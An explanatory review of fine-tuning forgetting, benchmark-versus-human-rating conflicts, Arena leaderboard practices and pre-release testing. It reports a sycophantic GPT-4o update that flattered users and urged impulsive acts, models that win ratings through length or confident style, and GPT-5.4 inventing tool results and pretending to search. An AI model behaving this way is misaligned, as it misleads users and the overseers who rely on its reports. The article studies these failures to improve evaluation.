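Reinforcement learning, unlike SFT, trains a model on its own answers. Researchers call training "on-policy" when the answers come from the model in its current state.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained the model on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and measured its scores on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and HumanEval. For reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Because results depend on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the Pareto fronts between new-task performance and scores on the unrelated benchmarks. Those benchmark scores hardly changed as reinforcement learning improved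 the model on the new task, but they fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

The proposed reason is that a task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy training finds one close to where the model started. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with working shown 60% of the time, correctly with a bare number 20% of the time, and wrongly 20% of the time. If on-policy training rewards any correct answer, it can remove the wrong answers and keep the ratio between the two correct kinds the same, at 75% and 25%. If the model instead imitates a dataset of bare numbers, it moves towards giving bare numbers 100% of the time. Both outcomes are fully accurate, but the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones is 0.22 in the first case and 1.61 in the second.

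Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, this kind of reinforcement learning ends at the correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting model. They also found that divergence predicts forgetting. The best predictor was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[D_{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the fine-tuned one, and $x$ is a prompt from the new task $\tau$. A developer can therefore compute it without any data from the old tasks.

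To test this thoroughly, they used a network small enough that they could repeat the experiment many times. They trained it to recognize items of clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then fine-tuned it only on the digits and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so this task too had many solutions. A curve fitted to the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights accounted for between 34% and 58%, depending on the measure. The proof uses the divergence in the opposite direction, which accounted for 93%. In the language models, the best predictor accounted for 71%.

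Two further experiments support the idea that forgetting depends more on the outputs a model ends up with than on the training algorithm. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the network's original outputs. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. The researchers tested these two features separately on the chemistry task. A method that used only the model's own correct answers did about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used right and wrong answers from elsewhere behaved like SFT.

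In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters and also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than SFT. Their tests of forgetting included whether the models still refused harmful requests. The KL penalty made little difference except in one case, when they trained Llama models to follow instructions.

They point out that the result is odd in theory. SFT trains a model to cover every kind of answer in its data, while reinforcement learning tends to concentrate on one kind, so one might expect reinforcement learning to make a model lose old behaviour faster. This happened in a simulation that represented the whole model as a single bell curve. In a simulation with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, reinforcement learning moved the new-task curve and left the old-knowledge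 curve largely in place, while SFT moved probability away from the old-knowledge curve. A real language model has many kinds of behaviour, so the second simulation is probably more realistic.

One of their findings is harder to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. They ran SFT on correct answers collected from the model before training. Shenfeld and colleagues' proof implies that those answers represent the perfect solution closest to the starting model, yet the model still forgot considerably more than it did with reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that a model trained repeatedly on a fixed sample learns the peculiarities of that sample. Collecting new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced forgetting, and it takes less computation than collecting them at every step.

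### Why the KL penalty failed InstructGPT

InstructGPT appears to be a counterexample. PPO also trains on the model's own outputs, yet it lowered benchmark scores, and a much heavier KL penalty did not fully restore them. Shenfeld and colleagues cite InstructGPT as a case in which a KL penalty helped reduce forgetting, but this somewhat overstates the result.

The type of reward may explain much of the difference. When a program marks answers right or wrong, training stops changing a model that already answers correctly. A reward model can nearly always score some other response a little higher, so training keeps changing the model. Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their rejection sampling also used the model's own latest responses, but a reward model chose the best ones, and the model lost more of its other capabilities as the reward rose. On-policy training evidently isn't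 enough to prevent that loss. *RL's Razor* compares methods that reach the same accuracy on a new task, and it doesn't establish a limit on how far a model will drift if training keeps increasing the reward.

It is less clear why a strong penalty didn't help more. OpenAI's penalty covered only responses to customers' prompts, but Shenfeld and colleagues could predict losses on unrelated benchmarks from the divergence on the new task alone. Both findings could be true, because Shenfeld and colleagues had no KL penalty limiting the divergence in their training runs. Under a heavy penalty, training may favour changes that the penalty doesn't cover, and the divergence on customers' prompts would then no longer be a reliable sign of changes elsewhere. The experiment with the closest labels is some evidence against this, because deliberately reducing the divergence also reduced forgetting, but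 it used a small network classifying digits.

Lin and colleagues tried the penalty with PPO as well, at strengths of 0.05 to 0.2. A larger penalty prevented some of the loss, but weight averaging was much more effective.

### Removing part of each safety update

Weight averaging scales back all the changes RLHF made, harmful or not. In February 2026, Sun and colleagues published a more selective method, orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA), which modifies each gradient update during safety training.

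Training adjusts the parameters using a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The parameters take a small step the other way. For a small step $\Delta\theta$, the loss on some general data changes by approximately

$$\langle g_{\text{ref}}, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

where $g_{\text{ref}}$ is the gradient of that loss and the brackets denote the inner product. If the step is at right angles to $g_{\text{ref}}$, the inner product is zero and the general loss stays about the same. The method therefore computes gradients on a few sets of general data, finds perpendicular unit vectors $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ that span them, and subtracts the matching parts from the safety gradient:

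$$\tilde g = g_{\text{safe}} - \sum_j \langle g_{\text{safe}}, u_j\rangle\, u_j, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\tilde g$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. In a model with two parameters, the general gradient might be $(1, 0)$ and the safety gradient $(-3, 4)$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary step is $(0.3, -0.4)$, which lowers the safety loss by about 2.5 but raises the general loss by about 0.3. The projection removes the $-3$ from the safety gradient, so the step becomes $(0, -0.4)$. This step lowers the safety loss by about 1.6 and leaves the general loss unchanged.

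If the safety gradient were $(3, 4)$, the ordinary step would lower both losses, but the projection would still remove the 3. The method therefore blocks accidental benefits as well as harm. The approximation also holds only for small steps, and the general gradients change as the model does, so Sun and colleagues recompute them every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO. When they computed the gradients only once, most of the protection disappeared.

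The general data consisted of 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and the safety training used 10,000 examples with refusals written by GPT-4o-mini. The table shows results for SFT on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. StrongReject measures resistance to disguised harmful requests, and the WildChat column gives the share of toxic messages from real users that the model refused. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and AdvGLUE contains language tasks with deliberately misleading wording.

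| | StrongReject | WildChat | SimpleQA | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 16.0 | 3.33 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| Plain SFT | 90.5 | 64.2 | 0.79 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| SFT, then weight averaging | 66.7 | 45.6 | 2.24 | 61.7 | 73.8 |
| SFT with LoRA | 95.5 | 68.8 | 0.67 | 51.4 | 69.8 |
| SFT with 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 26.6 | 3.47 | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| SFT with projection | 87.4 | 57.6 | 3.61 | 63.0 | 69.7 |

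Projection kept 93% of the improvement on StrongReject and prevented 82% of the loss on IFEval, while averaging kept 48% and prevented 63%. This comparison is a little unfair to averaging, since the table has only one averaged model and another value of $a$ would have given a different tradeoff. On AdvGLUE, projection prevented almost none of the loss, and averaging prevented about half. The IFEval result is also somewhat uncertain, because with 541 prompts the 5.7-point advantage over plain SFT is 1.9 standard errors if the scores are treated as independent.

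Sun and colleagues report an average gain across ten benchmarks of 33.9% with plain SFT and 39.1% with projection. They advise readers to check the individual scores too, which is sensible because the average is of percentage changes from the original model, and a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate it. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, plain SFT got 34 right and projection got 156, a 76% fall and an 8% rise from the original model. Without SimpleQA, the average gain would be higher with plain SFT (46%) than with projection (42%).

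The SimpleQA scores are evidence about whether the model had forgotten facts. In another run, Sun and colleagues replaced all their general data with 200 arithmetic word problems, and the model still scored 3.44% on SimpleQA. Arithmetic problems contain almost none of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so perhaps they protected something more general, such as the model's readiness to answer questions at all, which training on thousands of refusals would tend to weaken.

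Zheng and colleagues had tried a kind of projection on their data about invented people and found that it barely helped, with 13% accuracy at best. But they removed a different direction, the average across past runs of the direction in which early training had undone the old task. That direction varied a good deal from run to run, so the average poorly predicted the direction in a new run.

### What each method needs

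| Method | What it requires | Extra cost | How its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in pre-training text (InstructGPT) | Pre-training data | Doubled the time for reinforcement learning | Benchmarks, and human ratings on customers' prompts |
| Weight averaging | The old weights | Almost none | Benchmarks, a reward model, and GPT-4 as judge |
| Freezing the lowest layers | Nothing from earlier training | None | Benchmarks |
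| Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards | A way to check answers automatically | The model has to write many answers during training | Benchmarks |
| Gradient projection | A few hundred general examples | 61% more time than plain SFT | Benchmarks, and refusals of toxic messages from real users |

Weight averaging is the easiest to try because a developer who fine-tunes a model nearly always has the old weights. Pre-training data is harder to get because most companies that release a model don't release the text they trained it on. Projection took Sun and colleagues 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain SFT and just over 4 hours for SFT with general data.

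Only OpenAI had people rate the repaired model on ordinary user requests. Lin and colleagues used a reward model and GPT-4, so a person might still notice problems in an averaged model that neither penalized. Sun and colleagues used messages from real users, but only toxic ones, and all four of their safety benchmarks reward refusals. A model that refused every request would score very well on them, even though users would notice the problem immediately.

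## 2023 to 2026: when human ratings and benchmarks disagree

Human raters are more likely to notice that a model refuses every request than that its fluent answers contain factual errors. In 2023, several groups fine-tuned openly available models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the resulting models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested models of this kind with both human raters and benchmarks, and the results conflicted.

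### Copying ChatGPT's style

The researchers trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Most of the examples were conversations that people had shared on ShareGPT. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair and the majority decided. They rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. (This counts ties, so it isn't a win rate of 70%.)

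The benchmark scores disagreed with the human ratings. Natural Questions is a set of questions about short facts found in Wikipedia, such as who sang a particular song. The table gives scores before fine-tuning, after training on the broad collection of ChatGPT's answers, and after training on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of the benchmark.

| Model | Before | Broad imitation | Benchmark-style data |
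|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Broad imitation didn't improve accuracy on MMLU or HumanEval either, no matter how much data the researchers added. Starting from a larger base model improved scores on every benchmark.

Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the models had copied ChatGPT's style without acquiring its knowledge. When ChatGPT's answer to a prompt contained a list, plain LLaMA's answer also contained one only 13% of the time. Training on 150 million tokens raised this to 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model gives a wrong explanation of the difference between two learning algorithms, but organizes it as ChatGPT does, with an overview, a list and a closing summary.

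Style is easier to learn than facts because nearly every training answer demonstrates it, while a given fact appears in very few. The raters were unlikely to catch the errors, since checking a confident explanation takes expertise or time. The researchers had also removed coding prompts because crowdworkers couldn't review them reliably, so the ratings don't cover coding, where imitation had failed to help.

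The drop on Natural Questions may exaggerate how much knowledge the models lost. The benchmark counts only exact matches as correct, and training on ChatGPT conversations teaches a model to answer in sentences. The answers in the benchmark-style data were only a few words long. Those 6,000 examples can cover few of the facts in the test, so some of the gain from them probably came from learning the format. The evidence that imitation added little knowledge is stronger because it includes results on MMLU and HumanEval.

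The FLAN and T0 models had the opposite problem in 2022, when training on benchmark-like data left them far behind InstructGPT with OpenAI's raters.

### A higher win rate and a higher tax

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, measured both effects in the same models. To find out what reward models reward, they replaced the reward model with simple formulas and compared the results. One formula was the number of words in the response divided by 100. Others multiplied this by the share of three-word sequences that were not repeats, or by a measure of the response's relevance to the prompt.

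Every run in the table started from the same SFT model and used PPO with a KL penalty. The win rate comes from GPT-4's judgments on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. SuperNI is a collection of language tasks with written instructions and no worked examples.

| Reward during training | Win rate | SuperNI |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 23.2% | 34.9 |
| UltraRM-13B, a reward model | 34.1% | 28.8 |
| StarlingRM-34B, a reward model | 44.0% | 17.3 |
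| Length | 24.1% | 7.4 |
| Length without repetition | 41.6% | 13.1 |
| Length without repetition, and relevance | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Different rewards for open and closed questions | 37.2% | 34.9 |

Training with StarlingRM-34B nearly doubled the AlpacaEval win rate and halved the SuperNI score. The gain in win rate is about nine standard errors, so it isn't due to chance in the choice of prompts. The model had the highest win rate of the six trained ones, but a developer who looked only at SuperNI would have rejected it.

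Some of the loss on SuperNI comes from how the benchmark scores answers. Its metric, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, then combines precision and recall much as F1 does. As with F1, a correct answer loses points if it is longer than the reference.

The last row shows that win rate can rise without a loss on SuperNI. Kim and Seo used GPT-4 to sort the training prompts into open-ended ones, such as how to make a good first impression, and closed ones, such as how many films a series has. They rewarded long, relevant responses to open-ended prompts and similarity to a reference answer for closed ones. This achieved two-thirds of StarlingRM-34B's gain in win rate with no loss on SuperNI. When they assigned the prompts at random instead, the SuperNI score fell to 28.4, so the sorting itself helped. However, the method had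 the advantage of using reference answers, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

### Length, formatting and confidence

The reward for length without repetition does not depend on the prompt, yet it raised the win rate almost as much as StarlingRM-34B did. The responses stayed mostly on topic, presumably because the KL penalty kept the model close to one that already answered questions. The extra text evidently raised GPT-4's ratings a good deal.

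Rewarding length alone barely changed the win rate on AlpacaEval, where padding and repetition may have cancelled the benefit. It did help on Vicuna-Bench, where Kim and Seo compared models from a second set of runs with the SFT model, again using GPT-4 as the judge. The model trained for length scored 67.5, where 50 would be a tie. Models trained with two reward models based on people's preferences scored 59.4 and 61.3. On AlpacaEval's prompts, the length-trained model's responses were much more repetitive than the SFT model's and averaged 351 tokens, compared with 126.

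People have similar biases. Kim and Seo cite research in which crowdworkers often judged answers by surface properties such as how specific they were, while experts paid more attention to whether they were correct and complete. They also cite a study that found an assertive tone can sway people's judgments. Replacing people with a model doesn't solve this. When Gudibande and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge, its ratings followed the same trends as those of their own crowdworkers.

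Regression can estimate how a model would do if its answers were no longer than its rival's. Let $p$ be the probability that a judge prefers the new version's answer, and $\Delta$ the number of extra words in that answer, in hundreds. The simplest version fits

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\Delta$$

to all the comparisons. The coefficient $b$ captures the association between length and winning. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the length-adjusted win rate, $1/(1+e^{-a})$.

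Suppose a developer has 1,000 comparisons between a new version and an old one, with these invented results:

| Length of the new version's answer | Comparisons | New version wins |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the old version's | 200 | 45% |
| 100 words longer | 800 | 60% |

The raw win rate is $0.2 \times 45 + 0.8 \times 60$, or 57%, which looks like an improvement. In the first row, the log odds are $\ln(0.45/0.55) = -0.20$, so $a$ is −0.20. In the second, they are $\ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41$, so $b$ is 0.61. The adjusted win rate is 45%, so the new version is worse at equal length. The developer could read this off the first row here, but in real data few pairs have exactly the same length, and the regression uses all of them. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena publish results with similar adjustments, and Arena also adjusts for formatting.

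Adjusting for length can subtract a real improvement. If the extra 100 words contain a useful example, judges are right to prefer the longer answer. The mix of prompts can also skew the result. If the pairs of equal length come mostly from short factual questions, the 45% reflects how the new version handles facts more than how it answers in general. Adding prompt type to the regression, or fitting each type separately, would help.

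Adjusting for length can also correct ratings too little. The imitation models had learned to match the length and layout of ChatGPT's answers, so the adjustment would have left most of their high ratings intact, and finding their errors required checking the facts.

### How Chatbot Arena turns votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, collects preferences on a much larger scale. Since 2023, visitors to the site have typed in prompts of their own, read answers from two anonymous models, and voted for one or declared a tie. The site converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$ and predicts that it beats model $j$ with probability

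$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}$$

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed votes most probable. A model's rating is $400\log_{10}\pi_i$ plus a constant, where $\pi_i$ is its strength, so a 100-point lead again means a 64% win rate.

Two models can be rated on the same scale even if they were never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time, A's strength is 1.5 times B's. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A's strength is $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ times C's, and A's predicted win rate against C is $2.25/3.25$, or 69%. A's rating is 70 points above B's and 141 above C's.

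This calculation assumes that all the votes concern the same mix of prompts, but Arena's mix changes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models they examined. A retired model's rating is based on votes on older prompts. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the mix of tasks shifted halfway through, and withdrawing one model at that point changed the ranking of the other three.

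A developer checking a fine-tuned model should therefore have the new version and its predecessor answer the same prompts in the same period, rather than compare the new version's rating with one its predecessor received a year earlier.

Even a current rating depends on what Arena's visitors ask. These visitors tend to be developers, and many ask models to solve puzzles and math problems. In a set of 33,000 conversations that Arena released, dozens mentioned *Star Trek* but none mentioned Chaucer.

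### Private testing and the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues mainly accused Arena of letting a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 models that Meta tested privately shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested privately between January and March 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

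Choosing the highest of several scores inflates the result even if every version is equally good, because the highest score usually belongs to a version that got favorable votes by chance. If each score has a standard error of $s$, the highest score among two equally good versions will be too high by $0.56s$ on average, among ten by $1.54s$, and among 27 by about $2s$.

To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extend roughly 21 points either way, so $s$ is about 11 points. With that much error, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above its true level.

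LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* promised improvements but disputed several claims. Arena argued that the difference between the two copies' scores is ordinary statistical noise because their intervals overlap. That is correct, since the difference is only 1.1 standard errors. But a company exploits this noise when it publishes only its highest score, so the experiment supports Singh and colleagues on this point too. Arena also replied that any company could submit as many public and private versions as it liked, if there was capacity. Equal access would be fairer, but it wouldn't remove the bias from publishing only the best result.

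The size of the advantage is less certain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. For gains that large, scores would have to vary between versions by far more than 11 points, so the versions would have to differ in quality. Choosing a version that visitors actually prefer is ordinary product development. The two candidates that Cohere submitted for a larger model differed by 38 points, or about 2.2 standard errors, so some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

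A version can also be better for Arena's visitors without being better for anyone else. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same amount of data, changing only the share that came from Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, and used GPT-4o to judge their answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of training data from Arena | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
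|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. The researchers describe the risk as overfitting, and 7.3% of the site's prompts from December 2024 did appear again word for word in January 2025. But a model that improves on the kind of prompt its users send has improved for those users. Relying on the rating becomes a problem when a company uses it to judge how the model will serve different customers. The MMLU scores are also weak evidence of damage, because the model trained on the most Arena data lost less accuracy than the one trained on a moderate amount.

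In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard, which puzzled users because it didn't seem better than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Meta later acknowledged that it had used a version optimized for the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, and the ordinary Maverick did much worse. The published rating was therefore for a different model from the one people could use. Approval from test users can also mislead a company about its own product, as happened before OpenAI released its 2025 update to GPT-4o.

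### The leaderboard in 2026

LMArena's leaderboard policy, updated in September 2025, limits the list to generally available models and commits the site to logging changes in its methods. By 21 August 2026, the main text leaderboard had more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models, according to *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی*, a report on the rankings by the Iranian news agency Mehr News. That year the site also added a factuality measure, which extracts checkable claims from answers and verifies them. This addresses the weakness Gudibande and colleagues exposed, because a confident error can win votes but should fail a factual check.

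The top models are now close together. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall list with 1526 points (±10) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 1507 (±6), according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. With a 19-point gap, visitors would be expected to prefer the leader in 53 out of 100 comparisons. No OpenAI model was in the overall top ten, but GPT-6 Astra came fifth on the separate list for front-end web development.

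A newer version doesn't always get a higher rating. Claude Opus 4.8 was 27th with 1482 points, below Opus 4.6 (1503) and Opus 4.7 (1501). This apparent regression is smaller than the ranks alone might suggest, because a 21-point gap means that visitors would choose 4.6 over 4.8 about 53% of the time. The rating also doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 is slightly worse at everything, or better at some tasks and much worse at others.

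Very few votes can also change the ranks. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a study by MIT and IBM researchers in which removing two particular votes out of 57,477 changed which model came first. The two leaders were both versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal ratings, so the result is a good reason to ignore small differences in rank, but it isn't evidence that large differences in rating are unreliable.

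### When benchmarks predict ratings

Despite these conflicts, benchmarks and human ratings often agree. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the four Llama 2 chat models (7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters) on 160 benchmarks. More than 2,000 paid raters also compared the models' answers with those of GPT-3.5 on over 11,000 single prompts and 2,000 longer conversations, with at least three raters judging each comparison.

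Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. But on safety and adversarial prompts, models with higher benchmark scores tended to get lower ratings. Ratings for open question answering and for help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, were uncorrelated with most benchmarks. The researchers also fitted a regression to three of the four models at a time and used it to predict the fourth model's ratings from its benchmark scores, and most predictions were close.

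This evidence is useful for someone choosing between a small model and a large one, but it comes from only four models. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and almost any two abilities that improve with size will correlate strongly. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that three underlying dimensions accounted for the whole table of correlations, but correlations calculated from four models can never need more than three. The researchers warn that the small sample may limit how far their results apply to other models.

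A larger sample of models still wouldn't show what one fine-tuning step does. In this invented example, the same step lowers every model's benchmark score by 3 points and raises its human rating by 8.

| Model | Benchmark before | Rating before | Benchmark after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 30 | 37 | 38 |
| Medium | 50 | 40 | 47 | 48 |
| Large | 60 | 50 | 57 | 58 |
| Largest | 70 | 60 | 67 | 68 |

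The correlation between benchmark scores and ratings is 1 both before and after fine-tuning, and 0.89 when all eight pairs are combined. Yet in every model the two scores moved in opposite directions. The correlation is still high because the differences between models are much larger than the changes from fine-tuning.

Raters preferred the PPO version of InstructGPT to GPT-3, even though it scored lower on HellaSwag, QuAC and DROP when the prompts contained examples. These three benchmarks were among those that best predicted people's ratings of the Llama models.

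The same caution applies to Singh and colleagues' experiment with Arena data. They chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that correlation was also measured across different models. It doesn't guarantee that a model fine-tuned to do better on ArenaHard would improve as much in the ratings of Arena's human voters.

To learn whether benchmarks can replace human ratings for checking a fine-tuned model, researchers would have to fine-tune one model in many ways and correlate the changes in the two scores. Kim and Seo's table allows a small version of this test, although with GPT-4 as the judge instead of people. Across the six trained models and the one with randomly sorted prompts, the correlation between the change in win rate and the change in SuperNI score is 0.22. Without the model rewarded only for length, it is −0.77. Seven runs are too few to establish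 the true correlation, and some of the rewards were deliberately crude, but neither figure would justify using one score to predict the other.

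## 2025 to 2026: checking a new version before release with real conversations

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that had done well on fixed tests and with users. The company began to withdraw it three days after the rollout finished. The new version was sycophantic. It tried too hard to please people, flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through testing.

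### How the GPT-4o update passed

OpenAI builds such updates by testing many small changes to post-training separately and then combining them in one model. The April changes included fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback, and each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from earlier that week, says the cause was too much attention to short-term feedback.

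The combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, which use fixed datasets to test mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random group of users and compares their average results with those of users who keep the old one. In these tests, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

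This result was less independent of the training than it looks, because OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests count the same ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would therefore do well in the tests.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch. Some of them said this one felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while but had not added a test for it to the release process. It therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' concerns, and it launched the model because users in the A/B test had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

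The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Approval can rise as behaviour gets worse

In an invented example, 5% of conversations are about a personal decision, such as whether to quit a job, and the rest are ordinary tasks. A new version does the ordinary tasks exactly as well as the old one, and users' approval of those answers stays at 80%. On personal decisions, it praises whatever the user proposes, and approval rises from 70% to 90%. Average approval rises from 79.5% to 80.5%.

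Separating the results by kind of task would make things worse here, although it exposed the hidden loss on questions in the 2022 example. Personal decisions would show the biggest improvement, because the people receiving the bad advice also give the ratings. The developer needs a different scorer who can judge whether the plan deserved praise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them without giving better responses.

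After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to consider blocking a launch over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

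A sycophancy test will catch the next sycophantic model, but it won't reveal problems that nobody has thought to test for. To find those, a developer has to see how the new version behaves across the whole range of things people ask. An A/B test covers that range, but it exposes real users to an unproven model.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can avoid that problem by testing the new model on past conversations. An early form of this method used the prompts that OpenAI collected from its Playground in 2022. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the version that OpenAI now uses. That version builds on work the company published in December 2025 as "production evaluations".

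The researchers pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation only up to that message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. For known kinds, another model grades each reply using instructions fixed in advance. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to live traffic to check their pre-release forecasts.

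The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims to have finished a task. The researchers made forecasts for GPT-5.4 by replaying users' earlier conversations with GPT-5.2. The table shows some of these forecasts. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

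| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

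The first row shows the method at its best. False statements about tools more than tripled between the two versions, and the replay predicted the new rate to within 5%. But the forecast in the last row is off by a factor of 21 and in the wrong direction. A developer comparing it with GPT-5.2's live rate would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The forecast for emotional reliance is also worrying, because this category is one of the closest to what went wrong with GPT-4o. Its live rate rose by a factor of 2.5, and the replay did not predict the increase.

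Across all the models in the study, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For types of disallowed content whose live rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual safety tests, which consist of difficult prompts on which earlier models misbehaved, predicted it correctly in 7. Three of their six misses were on extremist content, where the difficult prompts produced no failures in either version and so predicted no change.

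Beating the simple assumption that nothing will change is harder. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecasts were closer to its live rates than GPT-5.2's live rates were in 11 of 20 categories, and Williams and colleagues found no overall advantage. The forecasts did better in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but that comparison is slightly unfair to the simple assumption, which is bound to do badly when rates change a lot. A developer also can't know before release which categories those will be. The researchers registered their first set of forecasts on 6 March 2026, but they improved the pipeline and revised the forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4's release and before looking at the live results.

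### What a replay gets wrong

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation itself. To show this, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have matched the live rates, but the rates for some categories were far off, probably because the replay used different software from the live service. Without these errors, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

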